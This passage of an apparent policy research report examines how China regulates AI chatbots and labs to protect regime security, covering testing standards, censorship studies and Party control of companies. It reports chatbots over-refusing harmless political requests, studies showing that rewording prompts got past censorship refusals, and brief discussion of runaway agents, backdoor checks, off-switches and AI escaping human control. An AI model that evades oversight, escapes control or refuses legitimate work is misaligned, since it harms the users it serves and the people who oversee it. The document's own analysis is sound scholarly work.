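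If a private lab with an outspoken founder and no official presence supplied most of the state's AI, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Party members on a lab's staff are only weak evidence for the prediction if companies such as breweries also employ them. A fair test compares labs with companies of similar size in other industries.

### Prediction 3: controls loosen when foreign competition threatens more than insiders do

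Paine summarises existing theories as predicting that rulers put coup-proofing first unless they expect a strong outside threat, in which case they put competence first. Economists have made a similar argument about technology. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialisation in the nineteenth century while Britain, Germany and the United States embraced it.

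In their model, a new technology costs nothing and multiplies output by *α*, which is greater than 1. A ruler certain to stay in power would always adopt it. But adoption also changes the cost to society of replacing the ruler, from *z* to *z*′ per unit of output. If *z*′ is low enough, citizens who would have kept the ruler under the old technology will replace him under the new one. Such a ruler blocks the technology, even though it would make the country richer, because he would lose power and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him afterwards.

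Rulers with a moderate hold on power are the most likely to block a technology. Rulers who face fierce political competition adopt it because they would otherwise lose office, and deeply entrenched rulers adopt it because it does not endanger them. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote that the Austro-Hungarian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia's tsar and elite also opposed railways at first, but changed their minds after defeat in the Crimean War because a technologically backward country invites invasion. Industrialisation then brought the unrest that led to the 1905 revolution, as they had feared.

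Coup-proofing mainly predicts when regimes will change their AI rules. They should ease the rules after a foreign rival pulls ahead and tighten them when the rival's lead looks small or a domestic company shows political strength. When easing, they should first drop the requirements that slow the labs down and leave political vetting until last. Looser rules would not necessarily make the labs more loyal. On Paine's account, a competent guard is loyal only when a threat would destroy everyone at the top, and a better American chatbot does not pose that kind of threat to Chinese engineers.

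Anastasopoulos and Lian offer another explanation for cycles of tight and loose control. Any system that predicts who is dangerous makes errors, and because real opponents are rare, most of the people it flags will be innocent. If it scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 percent of the time, it will wrongly flag about 10,000. Officials who tighten the system flag more innocent people and provoke anger, while those who loosen it miss real opponents. The authorities therefore tighten controls and then suddenly loosen them after a backlash, a pattern Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the abrupt end of most of China's Covid controls in December 2022, after nationwide protests. If controls on AI loosen after anger at home, with nothing new abroad, this explanation fits better than prediction 3.

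### Prediction 4: loss of human control gets attention where it also threatens the state

Coup-proofing predicts that a ruling party will take an interest in AI agents that break into government networks, spread political messages without instruction, or control weapons and power grids, because the party could not control a runaway AI system. It predicts less interest in slower losses of control that leave the party's authority intact, such as doctors no longer questioning a diagnostic model. The prediction is less clear for officials' own reliance on AI, because the ministry responsible would not want to report it.

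The most extreme scenarios cannot test this prediction. A system that escaped all human control would threaten everyone, so a government that worries about it may be thinking of its own survival, humanity's or both. Less extreme cases are more useful, such as a runaway trading agent that ruins thousands of savers and another agent that publishes confidential Party files. It would count against the prediction if a regime worked equally hard to prevent both, or if it neglected the risk of losing control of its own weapons. Binding rules, budgets and technical tests are better evidence than speeches, which are easy to make.

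### Prediction 5: rulers want machines that cannot mutiny, under central command

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings. It also warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because insiders, hackers, foreign enemies or employees of the companies that build them could take control. The guardianship dilemma would then apply to whoever writes the software and holds the passwords, rather than to officers.

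A ruler who wants such machines should therefore keep the power to activate and command them close to the top. Some of the resulting safeguards would help to keep AI under human control. Davidson and colleagues recommend a remote off-switch that works even if the AI system misbehaves, and a ruler who fears a stolen army has good reason to install one. They also propose that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that large orders should need several people's approval. An autocrat would gladly impose these limits on his generals but not on himself. More tentatively, they suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would make the weapons much less useful to a ruler who fears an uprising.

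Central command also gives an attacker a single target. If one AI project designs most of an army's systems, they may share a flaw that lets an attacker seize many of them at once. The reasoning behind keeping rival armed forces therefore favours using several suppliers, even if all the systems are under a single command.

This prediction is the most speculative because no army can yet replace its soldiers with machines. A ruler would contradict it by leaving command of autonomous weapons to regional officers, accepting a ban on their use at home, or keeping human soldiers because he trusted them more than software. That last choice would support Veitch's view of machine loyalty.

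### Prediction 6: bad news stays inside and outside inspectors stay out

Secrecy can begin well below the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how lower officials in a dictatorship produce figures that make them look competent. They underreport incidents when leaders ask for stability and inflate threats when leaders ask for vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software to the state may also overstate its reliability. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Officials who misuse a system this way are unlikely to report it accurately.

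Rulers and officials have different interests. A ruler needs to know when an AI system fails but does not want the public to know. Coup-proofing therefore predicts that regimes will demand confidential reports to the centre, publish little and punish people who publicise failures.

Outside inspection also poses problems for autocracies. Davidson and colleagues think a thorough audit needs access to a model's internal workings, training data and code. In an autocracy, this access may reveal what the state forbids people to discuss, and foreign inspectors might learn enough to copy or attack the model. Many of the other checks they recommend, such as legislators from rival parties, journalists and protected whistleblowers, are weak or absent in autocracies.

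If an authoritarian regime published accident reports that embarrassed senior officials, or gave foreign inspectors full access to a leading model, that would count against the prediction. Secrecy about weapons would be weak evidence for it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found that centrally directed systems, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight in democracies too. Whether a regime discloses civilian accidents is a better test, because democracies have fewer reasons to hide them.

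### Rival explanations

A government with no fear of losing power might still adopt many of these measures. Economic competition, consumer protection and regulators' wish to protect their own jurisdiction could each produce similar rules, but they would lead to different choices in some cases.

| | Regime security | Economic competition | Consumer protection | Regulators' turf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
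| What do officials test first? | Political content | As little as possible | Fraud, privacy, harm to children | Whatever the agency already polices |
| When do rules loosen? | When a foreign rival looks more dangerous than insiders | When companies lose sales or investment | When harms prove smaller than expected | When another agency takes over |
| Which systems escape the rules? | The ruler's own | Those of favoured exporters | Low-risk products | Those that belong to other agencies |
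| What follows an accident? | Reports to the centre and public silence | Silence if publicity would cost sales | Public warnings and recalls | The agency keeps the details from its rivals |

Economic competition is the hardest of the three to separate from regime security. Veitch notes that governments without democratic elections rely on economic growth for their legitimacy, so a policy that helps AI companies may also help the ruler stay in power. The two explanations can be distinguished only when they predict different decisions, as when political control costs money. For example, a regulator might delay a profitable model because of what it could output about the country's leader. If governments regularly approve such models anyway, economic competition is the better explanation.

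A regulator that wants to protect consumers has reason to test chatbots before release, since people everywhere want to be safe from fraud and data leaks. That aim does not explain testing whether chatbots harm the leadership's reputation. If consumer protection were the motive, citizens should also be able to use the rules against the state, for instance to complain about a police camera that misidentified them. Rules that bind companies but exempt the police suggest that the motive is regime security.

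Bureaucratic turf is an alternative explanation mainly for prediction 1. An agency that already censors the internet has the staff and powers to treat AI as a problem of forbidden content, and it will probably do so whatever the leadership fears most. Political vetting might then come first only because the censors were already in place. But the leadership chooses which agency regulates AI, and choosing the censors may itself reflect its fears. A change of regulator would help settle the question, because turf could not be the main explanation if the political tests stayed as strict under a ministry with no history of censorship.

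## Political testing of chatbots in China

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, the Interim Measures, followed in July. Prediction 1 is that an autocracy will test public chatbots for political content earlier and more strictly than for other dangers, and will place heavier requirements on systems with larger audiences. China is a good test case because the draft, the final rules and the technical standards are public, and several research teams have measured what Chinese chatbots refuse to answer.

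### From the draft to the final rules

Regulators relaxed much of the draft before adopting it. The table compares the draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
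|---|---|---|
| Political content | Output must "reflect" the core socialist values; bans subversion, separatism and anything that may upset the economic or social order | Providers and users must "uphold" the values; bans subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image and undermining social stability |
| Security assessment before launch | Every public service | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
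| Research and internal use | Covers research and development | Exempt if the public in mainland China has no access |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make output more accurate |
| Banned output found after launch | Retrain the model within three months | Promptly stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |

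The final rules kept the draft's political clause almost intact. They require output to "uphold" socialist values rather than "reflect" them, which is slightly less demanding. A noodle recipe, for example, does not reflect socialist values, but it does not undermine them either. The final rules also added a ban on harming the nation's image and a duty to report banned output to the authorities.

Most of the requirements regulators relaxed would have been expensive or impossible to meet. No developer can guarantee that a language model always tells the truth, and a security assessment for every small service would have slowed the whole industry. This order matches Prediction 3, that a regime easing its rules will drop political vetting last. Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the revision in a "Catch-Up Era", from 2022 to early 2025, when Beijing loosened restrictions on AI to revive growth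 after a crackdown on technology companies.

Article 2 exempts research and internal use. A bank's in-house assistant, a lab's unreleased model and a service sold only abroad all fall outside the Measures. The draft was less clear. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence could also mean only development for public services.

Article 17 limits security assessments to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot with millions of users clearly qualifies, while a tool that sorts invoices probably does not. Together the two articles support the part of prediction 1 about audiences, since a model with no public users cannot mobilize the public. They do little about insiders with early access because the Measures do not cover models still in internal use, but the Party has other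 ways to pressure owners and staff.

### One chatbot from training to inspection

The Measures do not specify how to test a chatbot. TC260 explained how in a technical document of February 2024, which CSET translated, and then in a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes. In practice it is the benchmark for registering a large model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Companies helped to write it, and the drafters listed in CSET's translation include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

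Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a general chatbot in 2026. Before it collects text from a website, it checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5 percent is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly content with any of 29 listed risks. It checks again after collecting the data, then filters everything with keywords, classifiers (software that sorts content into categories) and human spot checks. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates.

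Censors have already removed politically sensitive material from much of the Chinese internet, but a competitive model also needs to train on foreign sources. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the example of Wikipedia, which covers the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The developers of ChatGLM, Zhipu's model, have written that companies sometimes filter out such material with a blacklist of words and web pages.

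Once the model is trained, the company has to show that both the data and the answers are clean enough. The standard sets these marks, which are the same as in the 2024 document:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent clean |
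| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 percent free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

The chatbot must answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass the test by making its chatbot silent about China. It has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way and refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or designed to draw out banned content.

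The company writes up its results and files the model with the CAC. Under the 2024 document, it may run the tests itself or hire an assessor, and the people responsible for the company, for the assessment and for its legality must sign the report. Missing a required mark does not automatically disqualify the application, because the company can explain the shortfall and how it will fix it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites CAC figures showing that 238 services completed the process in 2024. Some companies pay agencies to prepare their chatbots for the test, much as tutors prepare students, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

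After launch, the company must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter banned material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose the number. Some filters are separate from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek's R1 model was tested on 646 sensitive topics, the service answered some of them only with the error message "Content Exists Risk".

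The CAC can inspect a chatbot service at any time and ask how the company chose and labelled its training data. If the company refuses to correct a fault, regulators can suspend the service. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie account of special CAC teams that checked how chatbots handled politically sensitive questions. They also describe an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

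Woo reports that the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months of a campaign. That figure covers everything the authorities considered illegal or harmful, so it does not show how much of the content was political.

### How much of the test is political

The standard's appendix lists 31 risks: eight under "socialist core values", nine forms of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven violations of other people's rights (such as privacy), and two concerning unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Between three and seven of the 31 are political. Three of the eight under "socialist core values" are about the state itself: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. Four more could cover political speech, depending on who applies them: extremism, ethnic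 hatred, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. The eighth covers violence and pornography.

Political risks receive disproportionate attention. Each risk under "socialist core values" needs at least 200 keywords and each form of discrimination needs 100, but the other 14 risks need none. The questions a chatbot must refuse only have to cover the first two groups.

A chatbot could fail every question about the three risks concerning the state and still pass the test of its answers. If a company writes the minimum of 50 questions for each of these risks, they make up 150 of the 2,000 questions, or 7.5 percent, so a chatbot that passed everything else would score about 92.5 percent. The same chatbot would probably fail the refusal test, where the three risks account for at least 60 of 500 questions, or 12 percent. A company could also write far more political questions than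 the minimum, and the CAC's own audits may be much stricter than the standard.

CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Party finds objectionable, but that it is unclear how far companies will follow them. The objectionable content it describes includes bullying, defamation and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

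The rules on other dangers are less exact. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard's requirements include no such clause. The standard asks companies to check models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger, but an assessor only has to confirm that the company has a method and keeps records.

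### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the trade-off between false alarms and missed opponents the autocrat's calibration dilemma. It applies to chatbots as well as surveillance. A chatbot's filter scores how risky each question looks and blocks those that score above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off stops more dissent but also blocks more harmless questions.

Take a chatbot that only just meets the standard, refusing 95 percent of forbidden questions and 5 percent of permitted ones. Suppose it receives a million questions a day about Chinese politics and society. The results depend on how many of the questions are forbidden:

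| Share of questions that are forbidden | Forbidden questions answered | Harmless questions refused | Share of refusals that block harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 50 | 49,950 | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 500 | 49,500 | 84 percent |
| 10 percent | 5,000 | 45,000 | 32 percent |

If most users ask ordinary questions, nearly all refusals annoy people who meant no harm, and hundreds of forbidden answers may still get through. A real chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes on everyday subjects than in the test, because the questions it must answer there deliberately touch on sensitive subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of its English prompts and 2.7 percent of its Chinese ones between July and September 2025. Many of the refusals were on sensitive Chinese topics.

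Testing on a small sample also pushes developers towards stricter filters. A chatbot that refuses 95 percent of forbidden questions overall has only a slightly better than even chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. One that refuses 97 percent passes about 98 times in 100. A cautious developer therefore aims above 95 percent, and its chatbot will block more harmless questions unless the model is good at telling them from forbidden ones. The 5 percent ceiling on refusing harmless questions limits how strict the filter can be. Regulators presumably included it because a chatbot that refuses too much is useless for the economy.

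Companies still have good reason to err on the strict side. A wrongly refused user may be irritated but has few alternatives, because China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, while a viral answer about Xi Jinping could get the company's service shut down. Users also adapt by inventing new slang, so the standard requires companies to update the keywords weekly and the test questions monthly.

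Chatbots that refuse too much may also hurt the regime. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that autocrats have reason to tolerate some criticism because it reveals corruption and failed policies. A chatbot that refuses to help somebody write a complaint about a local official stops the complaint from reaching anyone who might act on it. The company may still have the question in its logs, but the Measures require it to report illegal use, not grievances.

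### What researchers found in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations with each model. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some answers were false, including one from a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

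Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but responded to the same request about Chinese cities by directing the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the gap, because the requests were otherwise identical.

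The study also varied whether a request only expressed an opinion or would help to organise other people. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused these shares:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 24 percent | 54 percent |
| Against the government | 42 percent | 66 percent |

The models refused to help organise a rally for the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it, which fits a regime that fears crowds. Gary King and colleagues found the same priority in 2013 among the censors of Chinese social media, who often left criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. The chatbots blocked more widely, refusing 42 percent of criticism that involved no organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests, three of the four could usually tell criticism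 from organising, and labelled 95 percent of such criticism correctly. They refused criticism they could recognise as harmless, as one would expect if companies prefer to be too strict.

Liu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused to help with abuses such as rigging elections. Chinese models seemed stricter about political abuses than about other harmful requests, by 18 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. American developers also want their models to refuse these requests, unlike Pan and Xu's factual questions.

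Language changes how a model avoids political questions. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the user towards an approved view when asked the same thing in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that 23 percent of political answers in Chinese deflected the question without refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. Counting only refusals in English would therefore miss much of the control that Chinese users experience.

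Some censorship is in the model itself and some is in the service around it. Woo reports that much of it disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. But *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored without any outside filter. Models trained on R1's output inherited that censorship only imperfectly, and a simple change to the prompt avoided most of it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was any evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model derived from it that described the camps. By contrast, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models. The findings may differ partly because the sources looked for different things,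 since a refusal is easier to notice and train away than a slant.

A determined user can also evade the controls easily. Liu and colleagues used software to reword requests on authoritarian themes that Chinese models had refused in English, and obtained the content in about three-quarters of cases. This may be tolerable to the regime, because censorship that makes information inconvenient to find still stops most people from looking.

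### Whether censorship makes models worse

Censorship makes a model worse on the censored subjects. In Pan and Xu's study, DeepSeek gave completely wrong answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so no more often than the American models. For a government that wants to compete, it matters more whether the damage spreads to mathematics, coding or science.

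One test suggests that training a chatbot to avoid political subjects may also affect its other work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with vulnerabilities in 19 percent of cases under ordinary conditions and in about 27 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking case, since it gave no comparable figure for other prompts about Tibet or for Taiwan and Hong Kong. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. A more likely cause is that training a model to avoid certain subjects affects its work on related ones.

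Censorship has not clearly reduced the overall capability of Chinese models. Woo notes that they score well in international rankings despite it. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models, but shortages of chips and money could easily account for that, and nobody has compared two versions of a leading model trained with and without the political data. If the effect is small, as it appears to be, a regime can insist on political vetting without falling far behind, and there is less reason to expect, as prediction 3 does, that foreign competition will ever force it to give the vetting up.

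### Rival explanations

Training data could produce some of this behaviour without any instruction from a regulator. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may lack the facts. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some apparent refusals occur only because the model has no information about a politician. American models are affected too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused 23 percent of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

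Training data probably does not explain most of the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu found that each model's responses differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than Chinese models' responses differed from American ones. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers are not the main cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study that predated the Interim Measures, refused least among the Chinese models. Pan and Xu acknowledge that this is a single model with academic origins, and that they cannot prove regulation caused the refusals.

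Much of the standard concerns consumer protection. Companies must obtain consent before training on personal data, let users opt their conversations out of training within four clicks, and protect children from addiction. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Wall Street Journal that political content has always been the Party's top priority, but that some officials care deeply about AI's effects on children. Researchers also found Chinese chatbots less likely to produce violence or pornography or to steer people towards self-harm. These aims do not explain a ban on harming the nation's image. The Measures let users report a chatbot that breaks the rules, but give them no way to contest what the state wants it to block.

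Woo's sources say officials fear that too much regulation would leave China second to the United States. Economic competition explains why regulators relaxed the draft, exempted research and limited how often chatbots may refuse to answer, but it does not explain why the political clause survived, since that clause costs companies money and makes their products less useful.

Bureaucratic turf is a harder explanation to rule out. The CAC already policed the internet, and the 2024 document defines "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to the existing rules for online content, so the regulator may simply have extended its old list to a new product. Six other bodies also issued the final Measures, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, whose main interests lie elsewhere, and the Measures still kept the political clause. But those bodies may have left the subject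 to the CAC. No ministry without a history of censorship has taken over the tests, so it is unclear whether they would stay as strict under one.

Prediction 1 therefore holds for the order of regulation and for the size of the audience. China tested public chatbots for forbidden politics before it set any comparable test for help with weapons, and it exempted models that are not offered to the public. The written rules only partly support the claim that political tests are the strictest, because the same exam also covers discrimination, privacy and copyright, and most of it is graded with a single overall mark. In practice, the audits and the models' behaviour point more clearly to politics, and in particular to collective action, as expected of a party that fears its citizens.

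## Party and state control over AI companies

Because the Interim Measures exempt models used internally, the Party has to control a lab's executives and engineers in other ways, most of which it first used on other kinds of companies. Prediction 2 is that a ruler will place agents inside labs and keep the labs dependent. Prediction 3 is that a ruler will loosen controls when a foreign rival looks more dangerous than insiders, and tighten them when the rival's lead shrinks or a domestic company shows political strength.

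### Party committees and state shareholders

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in every workplace with three or more full members, and the Company Law requires companies to support that organisation's activities. A company's Party committee recruits members, holds study sessions on the leadership's speeches and reports to a higher committee outside the company. In a state-owned company, it also discusses major decisions before the board makes them. In a private company, it usually has no formal vote, and its secretary may be one of the company's managers.

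ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and builds the Doubao models, shows what the Party expects of a private company. In April 2018 regulators made it close a popular joke-sharing app because of vulgar content. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000, promises that concerned what users could see. A Party committee can pass on a complaint about content or notice that a senior engineer is unhappy, but a Party secretary on the company's payroll has reasons not to embarrass it.

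Party committees in AI companies are also weak evidence of how the Party treats AI in particular, because they are common across the private sector. By the Party's own count, about 73 percent of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017.

Chinese state investors also buy stakes of about 1 percent in selected companies, usually in a subsidiary, and receive a board seat and sometimes a say over content. The press calls these stakes golden shares. In April 2021 state investors, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In January 2023 a similar fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary that runs digital media. State-appointed directors can read board papers and object to a plan before the company carries it out, but the other directors can outvote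 them.

Both stakes are in businesses that show content to the public, so they fit the Party's concern with information better than a fear that a lab might use its strongest model against the leadership. A state director with a say over who may use an unreleased model would be much stronger evidence for prediction 2, but no Chinese lab is publicly known to have one.

### Permission to do business

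The Party's strongest hold on private companies is that they need its permission to raise money, open an app or launch a chatbot. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell some 34 billion dollars of shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the authorities halted the sale.

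Regulators had an ordinary reason to worry about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. But Ant had done this for some time, and regulators acted ten days after Jack Ma's speech, so they were probably responding to both the lending and the speech. Ant had hundreds of millions of users but could not resist. Ma largely disappeared from public view, and in January 2023 he gave up control of the company.

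In 2021, the authorities also fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars for monopolistic practices. That summer, the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York, and soon had its app removed from Chinese app stores. The app did not return until January 2023.

Regulators can suspend a chatbot in the same way. This stops the company's income but leaves its engineers, computers and model untouched, so it would do little against a lab secretly misusing a model. Suspension also disrupts more of the government's own services as the state comes to rely on the product. By mid-2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, doctors were using DeepSeek's models to help plan treatment and officials were using them to search for missing people.

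### Staff and foreign money

Controls on AI staff became much stricter after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its employees. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things the state might classify as secret. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

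InternetUA's *Fearing a Technology Leak* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that since the start of the year Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives also needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. An executive whose children are in China is less likely to defect. Officials planned to extend the requirement to more people.

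The travel limits on DeepSeek's engineers resemble the way dictators tie their guards to the regime, but rulers trying to prevent coups often want a dangerous man out of the country. Hafez al-Asad sent his brother Rifaat abroad after their standoff in 1984. Jack Ma, the businessman the Party had most reason to see as a political figure, spent months of 2022 in Japan. DeepSeek's engineers have no public following, and the state seems to regard them as an asset that a foreign country might take. This fear is different from the one in prediction 2.

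The Chinese government also limits foreign money in AI companies. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its 2 billion dollar purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters article, adds that the authorities investigated Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad for possible breaches of export law. In June they issued stricter rules on overseas deals. Around the same time, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups and making the theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

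State investors can influence a company without a seat on its board because they can refuse the next round of funding. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how much of the technology sector now relies on their money. Governments at all levels created an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

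Government-backed institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab give the state its own experts, who could in principle audit a company's model. They come closer than a Party committee to what prediction 2 requires, because they have the necessary skills and do not depend on the company for a salary. But the most widely used Chinese models still come from companies.

### Tightening and loosening since 2017

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese policy follows a cycle in which leaders use technology to drive growth when they think the country is technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. The table sets out Carnegie's four eras. The last column, which is not from Carnegie, gives the main sign in each era that leaders feared the companies themselves.

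| Period | Main policies | Technology compared with the United States | Economy | Sign of fear of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment, little regulation | Behind, but catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Early worries about recommendation algorithms |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Action against Ant, Alibaba and Didi; rules on algorithms | Leaders believed China had largely caught up | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Ant's share sale halted after Ma's speech |
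| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Softer rules on generative AI; plans for a general AI law delayed | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Little, after the crackdown |
| From early 2025 | Rapid adoption of AI; closer supervision of DeepSeek | Close behind | Weak | Investors screened, passports handed in |

The crackdown of 2020 supports half of prediction 3, because the authorities tightened control after a prominent businessman challenged them. Foreign pressure should have had the opposite effect, since the trade war with the United States had begun in 2018 and American sanctions were already hurting Huawei. Carnegie argues that leaders were confident about technology because Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and that the economy was strong enough to withstand the crackdown. The strong growth figures came only in 2021, though China was already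 recovering from the first Covid lockdowns when the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing.

Fear of powerful companies explains only part of the crackdown. The government also wiped out most of the private tutoring industry, whose owners were unlikely to seize power. Xi's Common Prosperity campaign against inequality and the preparations for the Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021 contributed to the crackdown too.

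The loosening after 2022 is weaker evidence than it first appears for the other half of the prediction, that a foreign lead loosens control. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and China relaxed its draft rules on generative AI the next summer. But the Politburo had already promised to support internet companies again in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and the CAC released its very strict draft in April 2023, five months after it. If the foreign lead had been enough to loosen control, the CAC's first draft should have been milder.

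The revision came after scholars publicly criticised the draft and large companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied against it. By then the economy was in serious trouble, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, signed the final Measures second, just after the CAC. In China the order of signatures indicates influence, so the planners had gained influence relative to the censors. In 2024 the premier, Li Qiang, was still calling for "a relaxed environment for the development of the AI industry" (quoted in ASPI Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion*, 2024). The economy therefore explains this turn at least as well as foreign competition does, though their effects are hard to separate because both pressures worsened in the same year.

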